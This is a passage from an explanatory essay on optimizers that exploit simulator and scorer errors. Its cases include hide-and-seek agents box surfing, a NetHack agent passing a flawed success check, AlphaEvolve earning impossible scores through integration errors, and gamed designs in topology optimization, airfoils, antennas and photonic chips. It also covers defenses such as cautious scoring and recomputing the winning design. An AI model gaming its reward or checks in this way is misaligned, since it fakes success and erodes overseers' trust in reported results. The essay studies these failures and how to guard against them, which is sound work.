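Reinforcement learning has produced similar cases. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were hidden and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no reward for it.

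After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers believed this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter.

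Surfing worked because agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, because the push has to come from something outside the crate. MuJoCo computed the resulting motion correctly, so the mistake was in how the researchers had modeled the agents' movement. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes before building their shelter, although small teams often ran out of time.

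*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes two more exploits from the same project. The first version of the playground had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the hiders exploited the way MuJoCo computes contact. By pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, they could force it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

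A team that ended training at 200 million games would not have seen box surfing. This fits the earlier result about best-of-N selection, that good outcomes from a short search are no evidence that a much longer search will also turn out well.

### When the physics was right

Sims also tried to evolve creatures that walked, scoring each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to travel farther. When a 10-meter pole topples around its foot, its center moves 5 meters sideways, which averages half a meter per second over the ten seconds.

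A real pole would fall in the same way, and a perfect simulator would have given the creatures the same score, so this was not exploitation in the sense used here. Sims didn't need to correct the physics. He changed the test so that the simulator measured each creature's speed only after it had settled into a stable position.

The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. Dharna and colleagues say that a simulated humanoid robot, like the hide-and-seek agents, exploited bugs in a hand-written physics engine, but they don't name a bug that it used. Normally the trial ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, but the researchers removed this rule to see which gaits would emerge. The robot fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly ever touching the ground. The missing rule may be enough to explain this result. People had relied on it to define walking,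 and without it the search found something else that counted as moving forward.

### What the anecdotes can show

These stories come from people who had something surprising to report. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. For the 2026 sequel, Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behavior could seem unsafe, and published 26 accounts, 16 of them new. Neither group counted the searches in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use the collections to estimate how often exploitation happens.

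Optimizers could exploit simulator bugs more often than the published record suggests. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, repeat the experiment and report only the final version. Exploits that nobody notices also go unreported. The record's reliance on memory is another weakness, since Sims's creatures were more than twenty years old when the 2018 collection appeared.

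Optimizers have exploited bugs in different kinds of simulators, including ones written for a single project, a commercial physics engine and MuJoCo. Both evolution and reinforcement learning have done this. Agents have also exploited errors in a simulator that was itself a neural network, and evolved circuits have used unintended properties of real hardware.

The evidence about current systems is thinner. Even in the 2026 collection, the cases that involve physics engines date from 2019 and 2024. Another case in the collection suggests that better optimizers find rarer flaws. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep underground. In 2024, researchers trained an agent with rewards based on a language model's judgment of progress. It succeeded 40 percent of the time by staying on the first level and eating a mold that causes hallucinations, which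 made nearby monsters look like other characters. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the game's success check accepted it. Earlier algorithms had never found this flaw, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more thoroughly.

### How people noticed

People often noticed the exploits by watching the simulated results. A creature that shoots through the water while barely twitching looks wrong to anyone who has seen an animal swim. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a video of "bloopers" in which the creatures cheat. The physicists who worked with Punch only had to look at where the atoms were to see that something was wrong.

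In other cases the score was too good. Feldt became suspicious because a hard problem had turned out to be easy. He looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, found none and then turned to the simulator. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold. When Krcah watched these creatures, he saw long poles with a heavy head that flipped upside down without jumping. This was another case in which the physics was correct but the score was a poor measure of jumping.

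A strange score can also come from a valid solution. A team that evolved gaits for a six-legged robot searched for the fastest gait at every possible amount of foot contact, including none, which they assumed was impossible. The search found one anyway, and the video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

Researchers can miss an exploit if they look only at the numbers. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved the boxes, and box surfing raised this figure only slightly. The reward was no more useful, because when two teams learn by competing against each other, a team's reward can stay flat or fall even as that team learns a new skill.

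Watching doesn't expose simulator errors in designs that people can't read, such as optical devices with thousands of tiny holes, and a suspicious score helps only if the false gain is large. If a search improves an antenna's simulated gain by 10 percent and half of that is simulation error, the result looks like ordinary progress. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to visualize their solutions regularly, which works for creatures and robots. Dharna and colleagues doubt that manual inspection can keep up with the number and variety of exploits that more capable systems may find, and they call for automated defenses that adapt.

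Some checks don't require anyone to understand the design. In the spring example, halving the time step cuts the fast weight's energy gain from a factor of 12,000 to about 130 per second. Real motion doesn't depend on the step size, so such a large change reveals an error. But this check wouldn't have exposed the error in the stacked carbon atoms, because their false energy comes from the equation, not the time step.

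### Search as a debugging tool

An optimizer that exploits a bug also reveals it. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging", and it can find mistakes that people have overlooked for decades. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept adding points. This raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

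The aircraft simulator led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software and clarify its requirements. This work helped start the field of search-based software engineering. Engineers can also use an optimizer to search for bugs directly. For example, the score could reward creatures that gain more energy than their muscles supply, rather than those that swim fastest. Every high score would then point to a bug, and nobody would have to judge whether the creature's movements look natural.

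However, an ordinary search for good designs tends to reveal only the errors that make designs look better than they are, because those designs win. If an error makes a good design look bad, the optimizer discards the design and the error usually stays hidden. In one exception, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were training a simulated robot arm to reach for targets. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they saw it swing its elbow away from the target and whip it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Their change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. They found the bug only because they knew how long the search should have taken.

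## How can a simulator without bugs still reward a bad design?

Every finite-element program replaces a continuous solid with a finite number of blocks, or elements, and a designer can simulate a wing at only a finite number of flight conditions. These known approximations usually cause engineers no trouble, because the errors on an ordinary bracket or wing are small. But an optimizer can produce designs for which the same approximations cause large errors. Structural engineers encountered this problem in topology optimization, where a program determines which parts of a region to fill with material and which to leave empty.

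### Checkerboards

*Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) describes the usual method. The program divides the region into square elements and gives each a density $\rho$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It searches for the densities that make the structure stiffest without exceeding a fixed amount of material. Gradient methods need the intermediate densities, but a workshop can't make half-dense steel, so the program penalizes these densities by giving each element only $\rho^p$ times the stiffness of solid material. With $p = 3$, a half-dense element uses half the material but has only an eighth of the stiffness.

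The optimized structures often contained regions where solid and empty elements alternated like the squares of a checkerboard. Sigmund and Petersson credit Díaz and Sigmund (1995) and Jog and Haber (1996) with showing that these regions came from a poor numerical model of the checkerboard's stiffness. Engineers had at first thought the regions might be an optimal microstructure.

In a real checkerboard, the solid squares touch only at their corners. A contact of zero width can't carry a load, so the pattern has no stiffness. The simulator gives a very different answer if it uses the simplest square element, which has a node at each corner and interpolates all movement inside the square from those four nodes:

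- Two solid squares that touch at a corner share a node there, so the program joins them perfectly.
- Suppose the whole pattern stretches evenly in the horizontal direction. Every solid square then has the same stress $\sigma$. If its sides have length $h$, it pulls each of its corner nodes inward with a force of $\sigma h/2$ per unit of thickness.
- Each node inside the pattern belongs to two solid squares, diagonally opposite each other. One pulls it left and the other pulls it right with the same force, so the node is in balance.
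- Since every node is in balance, even stretching solves the program's equations. Half the area is solid and deforms exactly as it would in a solid plate, so the checkerboard gets half the stiffness of a solid plate.

With $p = 3$, that is four times the stiffness of a uniform half-dense region with the same amount of material. It is also twice the theoretical maximum (a quarter of the solid's stiffness) for a real half-empty pattern that is equally stiff in all directions.

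This error also makes every design seem too stiff, because a standard finite-element program models only the movements that its elements can represent, and limiting how a structure can move makes it seem stiffer. The overestimate is usually small on a reasonable mesh. It is largest where the real deformation is hardest to interpolate, such as at the corners of a checkerboard, so an optimizer that searches for stiffness will move toward designs with those features.

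Rerunning the optimizer on a finer mesh doesn't remove this error, because the new solution can be a finer checkerboard whose squares are again single elements. If an engineer instead keeps the original pattern and divides each square into many elements, the material near the corners can deform and the computed stiffness falls.

Elements with more nodes help too. An eight-node element has an extra node in the middle of each side. Where a solid square borders an empty one, only the solid square pulls on that node, so the node moves and the false stiffness drops. Sigmund and Petersson report that such elements mostly prevent checkerboards in an older method based on composite materials. With penalized densities, they do so only if $p$ is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. When $p$ is 2.29, a half-dense element has about 20 percent of the solid's stiffness, which suggests that the checkerboard's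 computed stiffness was still about that high. Long, Loveday and Groenwold studied how the computed stiffness of a checkerboard depends on the element type and the integration scheme.

Some engineers smoothed the final picture, and many commercial programs did this automatically. Sigmund and Petersson advise against smoothing because it doesn't fix the underlying problem.

### Finer meshes and finer structures

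Even without checkerboards, the optimized design can depend on the number of elements in the mesh. Sigmund and Petersson show a standard test beam optimized with 600 elements and again with 5,400. The finer mesh should have produced a sharper picture of the same structure, but it produced a different one with many more thin bars.

For this beam, the finer structure is stiffer according to the equations. The best use of a limited amount of material often includes regions of intermediate density. A design that must be either solid or empty everywhere can imitate such a region with a pattern of small holes, and smaller holes usually imitate it better. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones therefore generally increases stiffness without adding material. Since the holes can always be smaller, no design is best, and only the size of the simulator's elements limits how small the holes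 become.

So the numerical error can be small even when the design is useless. The equations describe a material with no grain, and the score leaves out the cost of making thousands of tiny holes and the risk that thin bars will buckle. In other cases, a finer structure scores the same as a coarse one. For a load that pulls in one direction, a single thick bar is as stiff as several thin bars with the same total cross-section, so the score doesn't favor the design that is easier to make.

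### Filters and minimum sizes

A common remedy for both problems is a filter, which Sigmund introduced in the 1990s. Let $b_i$ be the benefit of adding material to element $i$, meaning how quickly the structure gets stiffer as the element's density rises. Instead of the true benefit for element $k$, the optimizer uses a weighted average over its neighborhood:

$$\hat b_k = \frac{\sum_i H_i\,\rho_i\,b_i}{\rho_k \sum_i H_i}, \qquad H_i = \max(0,\; r - d_{ki}).$$

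Here $d_{ki}$ is the distance between the centers of the two elements and $r$ is the filter radius.

Suppose each solid element in a checkerboard has a benefit of 1. The empty elements have a density of 0.001, because a density of zero would make the equations unsolvable, and their benefit is almost zero. Without a filter, the optimizer leaves them empty. A filter with a radius of 1.5 elements lowers the solid elements' benefit to about 0.48 and raises the empty elements' benefit to about 520, mainly because each has four solid neighbors. The optimizer therefore adds material to the empty elements, and the checkerboard disappears.

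The engineer prevents ever finer structures by setting the filter's radius in millimeters and keeping it the same for every mesh. The filter then removes details smaller than a certain size, which the engineer can choose to suit the tools that will make the part. A finer mesh gives a sharper picture of similar bars instead of more bars. A radius near zero has no effect, and a very large one spreads the material evenly over the whole region.

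In 1998 nobody had proved that the filter works. Sigmund and Petersson warned that with rules of thumb like this, "one simply produces pictures that people want to see" without knowing which mathematical problem one is solving. Bourdin (2001) analyzed a related method that filters the densities themselves, and proved that the filtered problem has a solution that finite elements can approximate. Such problems can still have many local optima, and *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) points out that the usual convergence arguments don't guarantee that finite elements can find each of them.

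Another remedy limits the total length of the structure's edges. With this limit, the design problem has a solution, as Ambrosio and Buttazzo proved in 1993, but the limit introduces a numerical error of its own. On a square mesh, a diagonal edge becomes a staircase $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the real edge. The limit therefore favors edges parallel to the mesh lines for no physical reason.

### A wing for one flight condition

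Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, tried to improve an airfoil, or wing cross-section, that he had designed in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He minimized its simulated drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed, and Daedalus needed to fly at values from about 1.0 to 1.5. Drela reports a 13 percent reduction in drag at the chosen value. But as he gave the optimizer more shape parameters, up to 40, the range of lift coefficients over which drag improved shrank almost to nothing, and outside that range the new airfoil was worse than the old one.

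The optimizer had put a bump on the wing. On a wing like this, the smooth layer of air near the surface separates, becomes turbulent and reattaches farther back, leaving a bubble of slow air underneath. Mixing in this bubble causes drag. The bump filled the bubble just enough to reduce the mixing, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated at the bump and formed an even larger bubble. At higher lift, the air became turbulent ahead of the bump, which increased friction and soon led to a stall.

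Drela then scored the airfoil at two lift coefficients, and the optimizer produced two bumps. With six lift coefficients it produced six bumps, although the drag between those coefficients was not as bad as before.

He saw the same behavior with a jet transport airfoil optimized at Mach 0.74, or 74 percent of the speed of sound. A slight bump removed the shock wave and cut drag by 37 percent, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. Optimizing for a second speed as well produced a second bump. Optimizing for four speeds gave an attractive improvement over the original across the range, although the airfoil still had four slight bumps.

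Drela blames the way he posed the problem, not the optimizer. The wing optimized at a single lift coefficient, 1.25, was bad mainly because the score ignored drag at every other lift coefficient. It would have been bad even if the simulated drag at 1.25 were exactly right.

Scoring a design at several lift coefficients also introduces something like numerical error. If the designer wants low average drag at lift coefficients between 1.0 and 1.5, the correct score is an integral over that range, and a weighted sum at a few points only approximates it. The approximation works well for ordinary airfoils, whose drag changes smoothly with lift. But an optimizer with enough parameters can lower the drag at exactly the chosen points and let it rise between them. Drela concludes that the number of flight conditions should grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters. The alternative is to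 limit the number of parameters or the curvature of the surface, which is similar to setting a minimum feature size in topology optimization.

Simulation error could also be present. Drela compared the original jet airfoil with experimental data, but he reports no experiments on the optimized shapes.

### AlphaEvolve and its scorers

Optimizers can exploit approximations even when no physics is involved. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write and modify programs that search for mathematical objects. A scorer runs each program and evaluates the best object it finds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched the best known result for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*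 (2026). Here the scorer corresponds to the simulator, and the exact value of the quantity it computes corresponds to real performance.

The first problem they tried asks for a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself is large, relative to the square of the area under the function, for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had proved that no function can have this ratio of overlap to squared area above 0.411 at every shift. AlphaEvolve eventually got impossibly high scores by proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the scorer's numerical integration.

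Such an exploit is easy to construct. Suppose a scorer estimates the area under a function from its heights at 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. A function that equals 1 very close to those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1, although its true area is almost zero. Similarly, Drela's bumps improved the design only where the score sampled it.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with a limited height and a fixed step width, an approach that had beaten the earlier bounds on several related problems. For these functions, the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width, so a scorer can find the smallest overlap exactly by checking a finite number of shifts.

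Another problem concerns graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The goal is to find, for each possible share of node pairs joined by an edge, the smallest possible share of node triples that form triangles, with all three pairs joined. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 graphs, each giving one point on a plot of triangle share against edge share. The scorer connected the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to take advantage of this and got an area smaller than the true minimum.

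With half of all pairs joined, a graph can avoid triangles entirely, but with two-thirds joined, at least 22.2 percent of triples must be triangles. Halfway between these two points on the true curve, a straight line gives 11.1 percent, but the true minimum is 11.9 percent. The researchers replaced the lines with a safe estimate, using the facts that the minimum never decreases as edges are added and never rises more than three times as fast as the share of edges. At the halfway point, this guarantees only that the minimum is at most 22.2 percent, which is far too cautious but can't be too low. AlphaEvolve could then improve its score only by submitting better graphs and placing them closer together, and it converged to the correct curve.

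Other exploits required other changes:

- **Nearly equal distances.** In a search for a polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance, an optimizer could make distances almost equal by pushing corners together. The scorer divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which made this unprofitable.
- **Nearly parallel cylinders.** In a search for seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other, nearly parallel cylinders could exploit numerical inaccuracies. The researchers required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units.
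- **Rounding.** Ordinary floating-point numbers keep only about 16 digits, so a function that dips slightly below zero can appear positive. For one problem about the sign of a function, the researchers compared a fast but "leaky" floating-point scorer with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem on packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions.

### Why mathematics allows a guarantee

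All these problems define the correct answer exactly, so the size of a scorer's error is itself a mathematical question. Suppose a proof shows that the score $S$ of any allowed design differs from its true value $R$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$S - \varepsilon \le R,$$

and a scorer that reports $S - \varepsilon$ never overestimates. The optimizer can still find designs with large errors, but it can't gain a false record from them. The proof has to cover every design the optimizer may submit, however strange, which is one reason to limit the height and width of the steps.

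Cautious scoring makes good designs look slightly worse than they are. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest rigid object that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. The researchers divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate is 1.84. Even the guaranteed volume is larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, which were about 1.74 and 1.77.

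Sometimes a proof can also turn an approximate answer into an exact one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The computed overlap was so small that simple mathematical results could prove an exact arrangement exists nearby. But for some sets of points on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted errors below $10^{-8}$ and left the proof for later.

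Physical simulators can offer only part of this guarantee. For some equations, including those for the bracket, mathematicians can prove limits on the numerical error. But no proof can limit how far the equations' predictions differ from the behavior of real steel. Engineers have to measure that difference, and they can do so only for brackets that have been built.

### Recomputing the winner

When a proof isn't available, an engineer can recompute the performance of the winning design and a conventional one on a finer mesh or with a different method, and see whether the winning design is still better. The winning design must stay unchanged, since optimizing again on the finer mesh could produce a new exploit.

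Suppose an optimized bracket scores 900 newtons and a hand-drawn one scores 700. With elements half as large, they score 750 and 690, and after another halving, 705 and 688. The optimized bracket's lead has fallen from 200 newtons to 17, so nearly all of it was numerical error. The remaining 17 newtons may not reflect a real difference either, because a new mesh can shift any score slightly. Engineers can estimate the error left on the finest mesh with a standard grid convergence calculation.

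Georgiev and colleagues used both kinds of check. When searching for polynomials whose size stays nearly constant on a circle, they measured the size at a limited number of points, then recomputed the results with more. For a problem about overlapping triangles, they calculated areas with a geometry program and checked them by sampling many points in the plane.

Refining the mesh may not expose a bad design. A finer mesh around Drela's airfoil might confirm its low drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, and only a simulation at other lift coefficients would show the problem. A beam with thousands of tiny holes would also keep its advantage on a finer mesh, because that advantage follows from the equations themselves. To see that the beam's design depends on the mesh, the engineer has to rerun the optimizer with smaller elements and compare the two structures.

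## Do antennas, circuits and optical chips designed in simulation work once built?

The three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched on 22 March 2006, carried a short wire antenna, bent at odd angles, that an evolutionary algorithm had designed in simulation. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the project, call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The satellites worked for the whole mission, and several later antennas from the same line of research also performed roughly as simulated. The record for chips is harder to interpret.

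### The Space Technology 5 antenna

The satellites had to transmit at 8.47 gigahertz and receive at 7.21. In every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, the gain had to be at least 0 dBic, meaning a signal at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions. Every 3 decibels above that doubles the power. The standing wave ratio, which measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna meets its cable, could be at most 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, and these limits correspond to reflecting about 1 and 4 percent of the power.

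Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe the first version. Each candidate was a short program with commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The program built one arm, and the computer placed three copies of it around the axis. A simulator called NEC4 then calculated how the antenna would radiate. The optimizer minimized the score

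$$F = v\,\Big(1 + 0.1\sum_i \max(0,\; 0.5 - G_i)\Big)\,(1 + 0.1\,N),$$

where $G_i$ is the simulated gain in one of about 800 directions, $N$ is the number of directions with a gain below about zero, and $v$ grows with the reflections at the two frequencies.

If an antenna has a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions and more than 0.5 dBic in all others, both brackets equal 2, so its score is four times as bad as that of an antenna with more than 0.5 dBic in every direction. If the gain in those ten directions is 0.3 dBic instead, the score is still 20 percent worse, although the antenna meets the requirement. Lohn and colleagues set the target at 0.5 dBic to leave a margin of about 12 percent in power for simulation error.

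Gain above the target did not improve the score. An absurd simulated gain of 30 dBic in some direction would have scored no better than 0.5, so the scoring did not favor designs with huge errors. An error that raised the simulated gain in a weak direction above the target could still improve a design's score.

The team also allowed for imprecise manufacture by simulating each candidate several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and keeping the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, whereas Drela's airfoil worked well only near the condition he had optimized it for.

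One shortcut introduced a known model-form error. The spacecraft was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, too large to simulate thousands of times, so the team replaced it with an infinitely wide metal sheet. Afterward they simulated the best designs again on a sheet the size and shape of the spacecraft's top.

The team built two antennas, the best from each of two evolutionary algorithms, and published measurements for one of them. They tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. The gain met the requirement, but the standing wave ratios were slightly above the limits. The team blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would make the ratios acceptable, so their statement that the antenna was fully compliant depends partly on a prediction. They compare the measured gain with the requirement and with a rival antenna, so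 we know that simulation error didn't push the gain below the required 0 dBic, but not how large the error was.

That antenna never flew because NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, which added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0 and 40 degrees from the axis. An antenna with four identical arms radiates nothing straight along its axis, so no such design could meet the requirement, however accurately NEC4 had simulated it. Linden and colleagues changed the score and switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to build precisely enough. Within a month they had evolved and built a new antenna, and it passed its chamber test.

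A contractor had meanwhile designed a helical antenna by conventional methods. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas were 38 percent efficient, one of each kind 80 percent, and two evolved antennas 93 percent. But the contractor had aimed for high gain near the horizon, as the mission managers had requested, so the difference in efficiency may come from the different goals as well as the different design methods.

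### Two later missions

The same research group evolved an antenna for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite. *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, by Globus, Linden and Lohn, describes about 150 evolutionary runs, each followed by a second search from its best design, and then a third search from the best 23. The whole process allowed for up to 25 million simulations. Most of the 23 finalists nearly met the specification, and one exceeded it. The score again included a margin, of 0.25 decibels, because "simulation is never completely accurate".

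The team analyzed the winning antenna with a more accurate simulator, WIPL-D, and tuned the antenna slightly with another evolutionary algorithm. They built only this design, and the measurements were "largely consistent" with the simulation. A search of that size would have had a good chance of finding even a rare error in NEC4, so the agreement suggests that NEC4 has few large errors among antennas of this type. But this evidence comes from one antenna, and WIPL-D wasn't a held-out check if the final tuning used its results.

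The best evidence from flight comes from LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014 with three evolved antennas. In *Comm for Small Sats*, Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014) report that limited flight tests found a slight shift between the actual and modeled gain patterns. The shift did not matter much because the link had power to spare. Engineers had planned for nearly the worst radio conditions, and the mission mostly used 34-meter ground dishes instead of the planned 18-meter one. The same shift might have mattered on a mission with a thin margin.

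### Why electromagnetics is a favorable case

Radio waves and light obey Maxwell's equations, which an antenna simulator can solve with little simplification. An airflow simulator, by contrast, usually has to approximate turbulence, and a simulator of a steel bracket may leave out buckling. For ordinary materials at ordinary power, Maxwell's equations are also linear, which makes them easier to solve accurately. Most of the remaining error comes from the simulator's assumptions about the materials and exact shape of the device.

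A simple resonator, in which half a wavelength fits into a length $L$ of insulating material, shows how such errors behave. It resonates at

$$f = \frac{c}{2L\sqrt{\varepsilon}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\varepsilon$ is the material's permittivity, which determines how much it slows the wave. For small errors,

$$\frac{\Delta f}{f} \approx -\frac{\Delta L}{L} - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\Delta \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

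A resonator that is 1 percent too long, or whose permittivity is 2 percent above the data sheet value, resonates 1 percent too low. At 15 gigahertz, that is a shift of 150 megahertz. An antenna that works over several gigahertz would hardly change, but a filter designed to pass a band 300 megahertz wide would miss half of it.

A wrong permittivity value in the simulator shifts the operating frequency of all designs on the same material by roughly the same percentage. This makes the results inaccurate but hardly changes how the designs rank, so the optimizer has little to exploit.

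### Radio-frequency chips from neural networks

At frequencies above about 30 gigahertz, wavelengths are short enough that metal shapes on the chip itself can serve as filters, couplers and antennas. Engineers usually design these shapes by adjusting the dimensions of a familiar template. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, describes a method that designs them in minutes without templates. The group demonstrated it on several metal structures and on complete broadband circuits.

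Like any surrogate, a neural network that imitates an electromagnetic solver adds its own error to the solver's. An engineer can find the network's error on the chosen design by running the solver once, but must build and measure the chip to find the solver's error. The solver's error is likely to be larger for a complete circuit than for a metal structure, because a circuit contains transistors, and simulators calculate their behavior from formulas fitted to measured devices instead of from Maxwell's equations.

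Researchers have continued to build what the networks propose. For *AI-Powered Inverse Design of Ku-Band SIW Resonant Structures* (2025), they built and measured a series of filters made in a circuit board, where rows of metal posts between two metal layers guide the waves. The Ku band runs from 12 to 18 gigahertz, so the 15-gigahertz example above applies directly. Some filters have resonances close together, which are the hardest to place correctly. A first network proposes dimensions for the response the engineer wants, and further networks correct the remaining error. Such corrections can make a design fit the network's training data better, but if those data assume the wrong permittivity, the finished filter will still resonate at the wrong frequency.

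*Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a network for designing metasurfaces, thin sheets with a repeated pattern that pass, block or absorb chosen frequencies. Once trained, the network evaluates candidates fast enough for an algorithm to search among them. The researchers designed and built three sheets, aiming to beat published performance with each. For one of them, a filter, the network produced a design with a bandwidth of 54 percent. They built the filter and a second sheet, which responds to signal strength, from discrete electronic components, which have their own tolerances. A circuit with an inductance $\mathcal{L}$ and a capacitance $C$ resonates at $1/(2\pi\sqrt{\mathcal{L}C})$, so a capacitor 5 percent too large lowers the frequency by about 2.4 percent.

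To work out how often such designs succeed, we would need to know how many each group built and how many of those matched their predictions. Published results are biased towards success. Fabrication is expensive, so engineers build only designs that have passed every simulation, and they prefer to publish the ones that work. The collections of simulator exploits have the opposite bias, because their editors asked for surprising results.

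### Optical chips and etching error

Optical chips guide light through thin strips of silicon. In inverse design, the engineer specifies what the device should do, such as send one color to the left exit and another to the right, and a computer searches for a shape that does it. Most of the tasks that Momeni and colleagues set for language-model agents are inverse design problems.

Suppose the device is a square 3 micrometers wide, divided into 3,600 pixels that can each be silicon or glass. Testing a change to each pixel separately would take 3,600 simulations for each step of the search, but the adjoint method needs only two. One sends light in at the entrance, and the other sends it backward from the desired exit. At each pixel, the product of the two fields shows how a small change of material would affect the light reaching the exit. The computer then adjusts all the pixels at once and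 repeats the process. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design*, an older review, says the main drawback of such classical searches is that the information gained from one design is usually discarded before the next. This is one reason to train a neural network instead.

The resulting shapes often contain tiny holes and islands. To make these shapes, a factory covers the silicon with a patterned mask and etches away the exposed parts. If the etching goes 10 nanometers too far at every edge, a strip 500 nanometers wide loses 4 percent of its width, but an island 100 nanometers wide loses 20 percent. Very small holes may not open at all, and sharp corners come out round.

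These errors matter because the device works by interference. Suppose two equal waves should cancel at the wrong exit after one of them has crossed 3 micrometers of patterned silicon. If overetching lowers the average refractive index on that path by 0.05, light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers arrives out of step by

$$360^\circ \times \frac{0.05 \times 3}{1.55} \approx 35^\circ.$$

The wrong exit then gets about 9 percent of the light it would get if the two waves fully reinforced each other. A simulator that assumed perfect edges would have predicted no light there.

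Engineers therefore simulate fabrication corners, which are combinations of the most extreme errors they expect from the factory. The simplest set has three versions of each design: as drawn, with every edge moved inward by 10 nanometers, and with every edge moved outward by 10. If the silicon's thickness and the temperature can also be high or low, the three quantities together have eight extreme combinations. The optimizer can then maximize the worst result,

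$$\max_x \min_c S(x, c),$$

where $x$ is the design and $c$ is the corner. Suppose one design sends 95 percent of the light to the right exit as drawn but only 58 percent at its worst corner, while another sends 90 percent as drawn and 85 percent at worst. The optimizer picks the second. This is an example of robust design, and it resembles what NASA's team did with random changes to their wires. The price is several simulations for every candidate. It also protects only against errors that someone has thought to include, and a set of corners that moves all edges together says nothing about rough edges that scatter light.

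Researchers at Stanford University reported measured losses for two earlier devices. Piggott, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer*, built a device 2.8 micrometers square that separates two infrared colors. It lost about 2 decibels, or 37 percent of the light, and less than 8 percent went to the wrong exit. Piggott, Petykiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design*, added limits on curvature to the search to prevent very small features. They built a device that splits light three ways, and it lost an average of 0.64 decibels, or 14 percent. The lower loss may not be due to the limits, because the two devices do different jobs. The simulator also predicts some loss, so the simulation error is only the difference between the predicted and measured losses.

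### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

Engineers can avoid simulation error by testing every candidate on a physical device. This is possible with chips that software can rewire in a moment. Lehman and colleagues count such work as digital evolution, even though the evolved designs run on physical devices.

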